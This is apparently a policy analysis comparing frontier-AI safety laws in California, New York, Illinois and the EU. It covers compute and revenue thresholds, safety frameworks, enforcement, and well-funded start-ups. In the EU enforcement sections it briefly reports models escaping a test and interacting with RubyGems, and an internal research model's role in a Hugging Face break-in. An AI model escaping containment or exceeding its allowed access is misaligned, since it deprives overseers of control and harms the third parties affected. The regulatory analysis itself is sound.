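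The lag matters most for a company's first model. A framework must explain how the developer assesses a model before releasing it, but an independent company with little revenue does not have to write one until well after its first release. Such a company can develop, test and sell a frontier model without ever telling the public how it decided the model was safe to release.

The same rule lets a company leave the top tier when its revenue falls. A developer that earns $600 million in 2027 and $450 million in 2028 stops being a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, even if it still offers the same model. It remains a frontier developer because that status depends on what it has trained. However, the law no longer requires it to follow its framework.

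A test based on the current year's revenue would shorten the lag, but a company might not know until December whether it was covered. Under the present rule, the company in the example knows by the middle of 2027 that it will need a framework in January. SB 53 therefore gives it no grace period. The Illinois General Assembly bill, however, does not require a developer to arrange an independent audit until 90 days after it first qualifies.

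### Duties on each side of the line

SB 53 places some duties on every frontier developer and adds others for large ones:

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish and follow one, review it yearly, and explain material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report for each new frontier model | Give the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
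| Internal use of models | No duty to report assessments | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make none about following the framework |
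| Employees | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |

A smaller developer can complete its transparency report without mentioning safety tests. The public will learn which languages the model supports, but not whether anyone tested its ability to help build a biological weapon. The ban on false statements doesn't solve this problem, because a developer doesn't violate it by saying nothing about catastrophic risk.

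The duty to report incidents is more substantial, but it partly depends on the framework that smaller developers aren't required to have. A framework must cover how the developer identifies critical safety incidents. The 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer with no system for detecting incidents may never have anything to report.

### Penalties below the line

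SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The clause allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause.

New York's act and the Illinois General Assembly bill have the same limit in their main penalty clauses, which allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Davis Polk also notes in *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* that New York reserves civil enforcement for large frontier developers.

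The gap in California's penalties may be left over from earlier drafts. In July 2025, the bill imposed duties only on "large developers", so a penalty clause that named only large developers covered everyone with duties under the bill. In September, lawmakers extended some duties to smaller developers but did not extend the penalties to them. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not comment on the mismatch, so it is hard to tell whether lawmakers intended it.

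Safety staff can sue any frontier developer, including a smaller one, that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This protects the people most likely to expose a hidden incident, but it doesn't penalise the developer for hiding it. SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so the state might also be able to sue under California's general law against unlawful business practices, but this is uncertain.

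### The argument from compliance costs

The main argument for the revenue test is that compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A developer needs staff to write a framework, and may have to pay for tests, outside assessors and better security to follow it. If this cost a hypothetical $3 million a year, it would take 0.6% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 7.5% from one that earns $40 million. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the committee reproduces, Anthropic made the related argument that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

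Anthropic's point is true of small companies in general, but the compute test already excludes nearly all of them. At the prices in the earlier example, a run that crosses the compute threshold costs at least $133 million, and $3 million is about 2% of that. An earlier draft of SB 53 included a finding that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers", which, if correct, made the revenue test unnecessary, but the enacted version leaves that finding out.

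The argument for the revenue test will become stronger as computing gets cheaper. Once a training run of 10^26 operations costs a few million dollars, companies will no longer need to be rich to cross the compute threshold, and the revenue test will protect some small developers. For now, it mostly helps companies that can raise very large sums before they have much revenue.

Supporters can also argue that new companies need time to find customers before they take on the same obligations as established rivals. But Anthropic warned in its letter that without SB 53, laboratories might cut back their safety work to compete, and said that the law would create "a level playing field". A rival below the revenue line can still skip the tests and release its model sooner. If its models are nearly as good as the leading companies' models, those companies will still feel some of the pressure to cut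 safety work that the law was meant to remove.

### The argument that risk depends on the model

Critics of the revenue test say that a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its developer earns. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. In a joint letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wrote that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million did not meet this objection, because it made the law depend even more on size.

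The letter quotes the governor's Working Group, which called general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable" because small organisations can build influential and risky models. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, one reason he gave was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed a law that still relied on model size and added a test of company size.

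DeepSeek, which both the letter and the Working Group use as their example, doesn't show much about the revenue test. Its models were below the compute threshold in October 2025, so the laws would not have covered them even without the revenue test. A clearer example is two companies that train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations, one with $600 million in revenue last year and the other with $40 million. Both models could give the same help to someone building a weapon, but only the first company has to explain how it manages that risk.

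A revenue test makes some sense for models that developers sell over the internet, because a model with few paying customers gives fewer people a chance to misuse it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that is stolen or that escapes control during internal use. Nor does it apply to a developer that gives its model away, which may have millions of users and no revenue.

A better defence is that legislators knew about the gap, as their findings show, and chose to start with the largest companies. The lighter duties give the state some information about smaller companies, but little about the risks their models pose.

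The Working Group also worried that tests of company size would cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties under the law unless it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and few companies would do that as an experiment.

A fixed revenue threshold is also more likely to affect when and how companies record revenue than how fast they grow. A developer that earned exactly $500 million has only the lighter duties, while one that earned a dollar more has all of them. A company near the threshold might delay a contract from December to January, or let a partner it doesn't control sell the model and pay it a smaller licence fee. But it would make no sense to turn down $50 million in sales to avoid $3 million in compliance costs. A fast-growing company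 could also postpone its duties by shifting revenue for only a year or so.

Outsiders would find such manoeuvres hard to detect. Listed companies publish their revenue, but most start-ups are private and don't have to. California's Department of Technology will have to weigh this problem in its yearly review of the definitions. Because its task is to make sure the top tier applies to "well-resourced" developers, it could recommend counting research spending or money from investors as well as revenue.

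## The European presumption of systemic risk and designation below it

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, so a start-up without a single customer can have the same safety duties as Google.

### The lines at 10^23 and 10^25

The Act has rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk. It defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks, but gives developers no way to measure either. The European Commission's guidelines therefore add a rough criterion that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission describes 10^23 as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would reach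 the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A model that meets the criterion may still be too specialised to count as general-purpose, and one that falls below the threshold may count if it is versatile enough.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. These duties have little to do with catastrophic risk, which the law addresses through additional duties for models with systemic risk.

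Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The European threshold is therefore evidence of capability, while the 10^26 threshold in the state laws is part of the definition. A provider can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. On a literal reading, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations meets the capability condition if it equals the most advanced models. But the Commission doesn't expect the provider to notify it or take on the safety duties unless it designates the model.

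The EU is also more explicit than the states about which compute counts. Providers may estimate the total from the model's architecture or from their hardware use. For example, 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The total must include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. A developer that spends 8 × 10^24 operations on training and 3 × 10^24 on generating private training text with another model has therefore used 1.1 × 10^25. It doesn't have to add the compute used to train the other model.

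The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. This stops a provider from restarting the count with each update, but it also gives new versions of older models more time to comply. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. If a company released a model in June 2025, kept training it, and launched a far more capable version under a new name in December 2026, the new version would also have until August 2027. The Commission accepts that some current releases may be in this position, and that identifying them may require unpublished details of their training, so an outsider who sees a powerful new model without a framework can't assume that its provider is in breach.

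### Notification and the right to rebut

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes 10^25 operations or once it knows that the model will. The Commission expects providers to estimate compute before a large pre-training run begins, so the two weeks can start before training does. California has no equivalent requirement, so a company there can become a frontier developer without telling the state.

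The provider can then try to rebut the presumption. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the provider must argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks despite its training compute. In practice, the provider needs evidence, such as test results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Good safeguards generally don't help, because in the Commission's view they reduce a systemic risk but don't change whether the model presents one. The safety duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it accepts the argument. The Commission can also attach conditions for reassessing the model.

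Letting companies rebut the presumption reduces the problem of over-inclusion. A company that used as much compute in 2026 as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and got a model no better than that one, would have a good case for release from the duties, but it would have to make that case itself for each model.

The standard set by "the most advanced models" also rises over time. As the best models improve, a provider can argue that its own has fallen behind, even if it can still do everything that worried regulators a year earlier. A relative test therefore lets through increasingly capable models, as a fixed compute threshold does. This makes sense if defences improve along with the leading models, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a model capable of providing it, even if better models exist.

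### Designation below the line

The Commission can designate a model with less than 10^25 operations on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
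- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results in benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Compute is only one criterion, so the Commission could designate an efficient model based on its test results, or a somewhat weaker model because a very large number of people use it.

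Designation requires someone to notice the model first, and a provider that stays below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission. A persuasive case for designation also needs evaluations, which are easiest to run once the model is on sale. Until the model is designated, the provider has no duty to assess systemic risk. Designation is therefore better at closing a coverage gap after a release than at ensuring that the provider tests the model beforehand. It could still help considerably with later versions, since a provider that knows designation is possible has a reason to prepare.

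### From Article 55 to a written framework

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models and the hardware they run on from theft and unauthorised access.

The Safety and Security Framework, which the article doesn't mention, comes from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Under Measure 1.1 of that chapter, signatories agree to set out in the framework how they will assess and mitigate the risks.

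The framework must cover tests, and according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), it must also describe who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the management works. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which a small developer may find harder than writing the framework.

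A signatory gives its framework to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. Under the Code, the signatory publishes only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A provider could therefore comply fully with the Code without making its frontier safety framework public. California requires large developers to publish the framework itself.

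Providers that don't sign the Code still have all the duties in Article 55. They have to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and explain to the Commission why those means are adequate. A non-signatory could in theory do this without a single framework document, but it would still need written evidence of its evaluations, its reasons for accepting the remaining risk and its security measures. Signatories don't have to argue that their method is adequate, because the Commission has already judged that the Code is.

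### Relief for small firms

The EU makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, roughly those with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. But most of the relief the Commission lists has little to do with systemic risk. Simplified documentation and quality management, for instance, are for high-risk AI *systems*, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and border control. A small company with a systemic-risk model still has to evaluate it, mitigate its risks, secure it and report incidents.

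Size matters more when the Commission sets a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €15 million, more than a third of its turnover, rather than the €1.2 million that 3% would give. Regulators are supposed to take a small firm's position into account, so a fine that large is unlikely for a first mistake. Still, the Act exposes small providers to a larger penalty relative to turnover than large ones, while California's main penalty clause doesn't apply to developers with revenue below $500 million.

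### Models that never reach the European market

These rules apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Releasing a model for free download can count. Providers of open-source models are excused from some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

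A company that offers its model only in America and Asia hasn't placed it on the EU market, so it has no obligations under the Act for that model. Withholding a model from the EU is a simple way to avoid these obligations, but it is expensive for a company that wants European customers.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers models that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the safety research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a model available exclusively within the provider that developed it. Apollo considers automated AI research one of the most consequential uses of such models. The Commission's position is that internal use counts as placing on the market at least when it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. An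 internal model that checks every answer of a chatbot sold in Germany probably qualifies, but one that only helps engineers design next year's model may not, even if that later model will be sold in Germany.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of the Act's opening provisions on scope that would cover internal models, and tests them against objections, including one based on the Act's exemption for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a company could describe almost any unreleased model that way.

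The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. This is easy to reconcile with the definition if the model eventually goes on sale, because its provider can prepare for the duties during training, but much harder if the company never intends to sell it. If a company sells one version in Europe and keeps a stronger version from the same pre-training run for itself, the Commission counts both as the same model and could argue that the whole family is on the market. That argument would not cover an internal model that was trained separately.

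It is unclear whether the EU's incident rules cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, and the rules may not apply if that model was not on the market. They are wider than California's rules, since the Commission reads them as covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, even if no one is injured.

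Experts disagree on this. Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product enters the market, and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are sufficient but that the AI Office lacks resources and political backing. The Commission seems to side with Benifei. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. This implies that the Commission believes the duty can apply to an accident during testing, though a court could disagree.

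### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are still its first tool of choice according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, require safeguards, and impose fines. It can ask a provider to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

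The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that only some of the most advanced developers received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. The additional questions concerned protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, so the large number of requests is a poor guide to how many providers the Commission is examining for safety.

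The Commission's tone sharpened in September, when a spokesman quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases. In October, Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests for information, and Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed are the same as in August, so these may be the August requests with the recipients now named, rather than a further step.

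A request for information is a modest measure, but companies have to answer it. If one doesn't, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company, according to Euractiv. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests a necessary first step that would not be enough to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing restrictions on a model can say that it has shut that model down and is now using another. The Commission may then be investigating a model that no longer exists. A framework that also applies to the provider's next model would be more useful here than a recall.

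### How many models exceed 10^25

About 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 operations by April 2025, according to Epoch AI data that Kumar and Manning cite. Only two had passed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models above the 10^23 guideline. Epoch, like the Commission, treats all versions from one pre-training run as a single model, so its figures are a better guide to the EU's workload than a list of product names.

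Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will be above the European line by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They projected that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for models above the American line of 10^26 by the same date is 81. If both medians are right, about half of the models above the European line will also be above the American one.

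The AI Office could have fewer models to supervise than forecast, because some will never be sold in Europe and some may not be general-purpose. It could have more if companies that heavily modify other developers' models become providers themselves, which under the Commission's guidelines usually requires a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute as they did before 2024, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that at least one leading developer has found better uses for it than ever larger training runs.

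Even the lower end of the forecast would be a lot for a unit of 36 people, which is one reason for the complaint that the threshold is out of date. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023, that tens of models would pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so, and the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission can change it without a new law, because the Act empowers it to amend the threshold and to add benchmarks and other indicators, and requires it to do so when technological developments make it necessary.

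The complaint is right that 10^25 no longer picks out the most advanced models. At the chip prices used earlier for New York's cost test, a run of that size costs about $13 million, which many companies can afford. But raising the threshold to 10^26 would have been a mistake in 2026, since the presumption would no longer have covered some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier. Providers of mediocre models caught by a low threshold can rebut the presumption with their own evidence, whereas the Commission has to find the dangerous models that a high threshold misses. Unless the Commission's staff grows a great deal, a threshold that is too low is preferable to one that is too high.

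### One developer under two laws

A hypothetical company trains a chatbot model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in both Europe and California. It has no parent company, and its revenue last year was $50 million. At the same chip prices, the training run cost about $67 million, more than the company's annual revenue.

In the EU, the company should have estimated its total training compute before training and notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it would pass 10^25 floating-point operations. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company can try to show that its model is well behind the leading models, but meanwhile it has to meet all the duties in Article 55. If it signs the Code of Practice, it also needs a Safety and Security Framework. If it has fewer than 250 staff, it may count as a small enterprise, which could reduce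 a fine but wouldn't remove any of its duties.

In California, the company has trained nothing above 10^26 operations, so it has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

Changing one or two facts shows which test matters:

| Change to the example | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| None | All systemic-risk duties | No duty |
| Revenue of $5 billion | All systemic-risk duties | No duty |
| Training compute of 2 × 10^26 | All systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties, no framework |
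| Revenue of $5 billion and training compute of 2 × 10^26 | All systemic-risk duties | Published framework and all other duties |
| Training compute of 8 × 10^24 | General-purpose duties only, unless the Commission designates the model | No duty |
| Model not placed on the EU market | No duty | No duty |

If California lowered its compute threshold to 10^25, the original company would take on the lighter duties but still would not have to publish a framework, because its revenue is too low. Removing the revenue test alone would not change the company's duties. California would have to do both to get the result the EU already has. Even then, the two could differ on publication, because the Code of Practice may let the company give its framework to the AI Office without publishing it.

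## New well-funded companies and research institutions

Investors have put billions of dollars into AI companies that have sold little or nothing. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) calls them "neolabs", billion-dollar start-ups whose founders left the big laboratories. They can afford to train very large models, but most probably earn far too little to count as large frontier developers.

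### Three companies compared

FutureSearch expects Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI to reach the frontier well before the rest of these companies. The table shows the three companies' positions in early December 2026.

| | SSI | Thinking Machines Lab | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer | Misha Laskin, formerly a researcher at Google DeepMind |
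| Capital raised | About $8 billion (known) | At least $2 billion (known) | About $4.6 billion (estimated) |
| Latest annual revenue | Probably none, as it has no product (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Models released | None (known) | Inkling, July 2026 (known) | Beam, October 2026 (known) |
| Compute of released model | No released model | 1.1 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^25 (estimated) | Roughly 10^25, very probably below 10^26 (estimated) |
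| Published safety framework | None known | None known | None known |
| Why the state laws require no framework | Revenue too low; compute unknown | Compute too low, whatever its revenue | Compute too low, and probably revenue too |

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia in July 2026. FutureSearch warns that company-profile websites give funding totals as high as $14.1 billion, and that one of them lists a fabricated $1.2 million in revenue for SSI, which has nothing to sell.

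Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $12 billion, according to 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks to raise more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, and in November *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) put the target at $5 billion. The company charges for Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models, so it has some revenue, but there is no reliable figure for how much.

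Reflection spends about $150 million a month, according to FutureSearch. FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's revenue is $35 million a year by the end of 2027, with a range of $1 million to $350 million. Even the top of that range is below the $500 million threshold, so the revenue test would exempt Reflection throughout 2028 even if it had trained a statutory frontier model by then. The forecast could be too low, because Reflection has preliminary agreements with the US Department of Energy, the Pentagon and a Korean partner that wants a 250-megawatt data centre. None of these agreements has a price yet.

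FutureSearch expects three other companies, Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs, to develop their first frontier models later, with median dates between 2036 and 2039.

### What Thinking Machines and Reflection have trained

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate training compute. The model has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens:

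6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

This leaves out reinforcement learning, which took most of the compute in the later stages of training. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reports that the company collected more than 30 million attempts at tasks for this purpose. The length of the attempts isn't public, but Inkling can handle at most a million tokens at a time. If all 30 million attempts were that long, the model would have processed 3 × 10^13 tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six more, so the total would be:

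8 × (41 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

This allowance is generous, since real attempts are usually much shorter, but it still brings the total to only about 2.1 × 10^25. Inkling is therefore not a frontier model under the statutes. Unless Thinking Machines has privately trained a much larger model, the company isn't a frontier developer either, and the states don't require a transparency report, incident report or framework from it.

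Thinking Machines Lab's next model may be further from the threshold. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a machine-written news brief, reports that in November the company announced Inkling 2 Small, which has 17 billion active parameters. A model of that size would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 980 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Inkling was trained on.

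The training compute of Reflection's Beam is harder to estimate. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the model has about 500 billion parameters and that the company trained it for two months on several thousand high-end chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. At 40% of that speed, 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.0 × 10^25 operations in 60 days.

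The true figure could be several times higher. If Reflection had 9,000 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, and 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed again, the total would be 9.2 × 10^25, still below the American threshold. Beam could exceed that threshold only if every one of these guesses were at or above the top of its range.

The three state laws thus exempt both companies through the compute test. Removing the revenue test would change nothing for either of them.

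EU law treats them differently. Thinking Machines Lab placed Inkling on the EU market on 15 July 2026, according to its summary of the model's training data (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). If the estimate above is right, training Inkling took just over 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. In that case, the company should have notified the European Commission, and it must meet the full safety duties unless the Commission accepts that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. The estimate for the main training run is only 11% above the threshold, so a small error could put that run below it, but reinforcement learning adds to the total. Reflection may be in the same position, since anyone can download Beam's weights and a free release can count as placing a model on the market.

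### A company that has released nothing

Of the three, the revenue test might matter today only for SSI. In more than two years it has published no model, product or paper, so outsiders can't tell whether it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects Nvidia's money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. In an interview the same month, Sutskever justified the deal by saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

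SSI has an office in Palo Alto, so it would become a frontier developer under California law if it began a training run that it expected to pass 10^26 operations. With no revenue, it would have only the lighter duties, most of which apply only when a developer releases a model. SSI would not have to publish a transparency report for an unreleased model, and only large frontier developers must tell the state about the risks of internal use. SSI could therefore build the most capable model in the world without having to tell California that it exists, unless it had a critical safety incident to report.

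SSI could remain exempt for years. FutureSearch estimates a 40% chance that SSI will publish nothing before the end of 2028, and a 30% chance that its first public step will be a product or a hosted model. Sutskever has softened the original plan to release nothing before superintelligence, and now says that even a direct path to it would involve gradual release. SSI would still be exempt for some time after its first sale, because the $500 million test is based on the previous year's revenue.

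Nvidia's investment probably doesn't put SSI over the $500 million revenue threshold. Nvidia earns far more than that each year, but its revenue counts only if it controls SSI. At SSI's last known valuation of $32 billion, a new investment of $5 billion would buy about 14% of the company. Neither side has disclosed the terms, so the stake could be larger or carry special rights, but priority access to Nvidia's chips looks like a supply arrangement rather than control over management.

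xAI shows how ownership can bring a young company under the law. Outside estimates put some of its models above 10^26 operations in 2025. It is now part of SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so SpaceX's revenue counts towards the $500 million, and xAI can't rely on being new. The same could happen to Reflection. Turing Post notes that reports in October of further Nvidia investment or a takeover had not led to a completed deal. If Nvidia did buy Reflection, the start-up would meet the revenue test immediately, but it would still need to train a much larger model before it owed a framework.

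### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a run depends mainly on the price of an hour on a chip and on how much of the chip's top speed the developer can use. Large customers rarely disclose what they pay, but Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI allow an estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. During that year, its computing power grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100 chips to about 1.7 million. If growth was steady in percentage terms, the average was about 900,000 chips:

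- 900,000 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.9 billion chip-hours
- $16 billion ÷ 7.9 billion chip-hours ≈ $2.00 per chip-hour

Epoch AI reports that prices rose by about 30% in 2026, which gives $2.60. At 40% of top speed, the sum for a run just over the American threshold is:

- 10^26 operations ÷ (1.42 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour) ≈ 70 million chip-hours
- 70 million chip-hours × $2.60 ≈ $183 million

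That is more than the $133 million in the earlier examples, which assumed $2 an hour. The developer would need about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Using more or less of the chips' speed changes the cost as follows:

| Share of top speed | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94 million | $243 million |
| 40% | 70 million | $183 million |
| 50% | 56 million | $146 million |

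A small customer without a long contract might pay more, and at $4 an hour the middle estimate rises to $281 million. At the original price, a developer that trained entirely with 8-bit numbers at twice the speed could cut the estimate to about $91 million.

All three companies could afford a $183 million run. SSI has raised enough for more than 40, Reflection for 25 and Thinking Machines for at least ten, though they also have to pay for staff, experiments and other expenses. Such a run would cost Reflection slightly more than it now spends in five weeks.

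Chips are also unlikely to be a lasting obstacle. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.25 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to electricity, that is equivalent to about 224,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in 13 days if they did nothing else. FutureSearch expects Thinking Machines to have 0.7 gigawatts by the end of 2028, enough to do the same in five days. Both companies could therefore become frontier developers on short notice, without another round of investment or any new customers.

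One large training run costs much less than competing with the leading developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, more than SSI has raised in total. A run of 10^26 operations would have cost less than 2% of that. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, but some pays for the experiments a company uses to work out how to train its next model. A start-up that can afford the run may not be able to afford those experiments.

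Inkling and Beam are below the threshold because both companies chose to train a smaller model, which is also cheaper for customers to use, though they could have afforded a larger run. Anthropic disclosed that it advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that a well-funded start-up may never need to cross the threshold.

A training-cost test like the one in New York's first act would treat these companies differently from a revenue test. At the prices above, a run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, so SSI would have come under that act once it had trained such a model, even with no sales. Inkling would have stayed outside the act because its main run would cost about $20 million at the same prices and is also below the act's compute threshold.

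### Universities, non-profit laboratories and public models

Universities have talent but seldom the computing power for a model of this size. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025, is among the largest models from public institutions. It has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained the model on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

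Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, trained its OLMo 2 32B model on about 6 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Apertus used about one-sixteenth of the training compute set by the American threshold, and OLMo 2 used less than one-eightieth.

The gap is hard to close with public supercomputers. The Swiss centre's machine, Alps, has about 10,750 chips comparable to the H100. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of it for about nine months, and no other scientist in the country could use it during that time.

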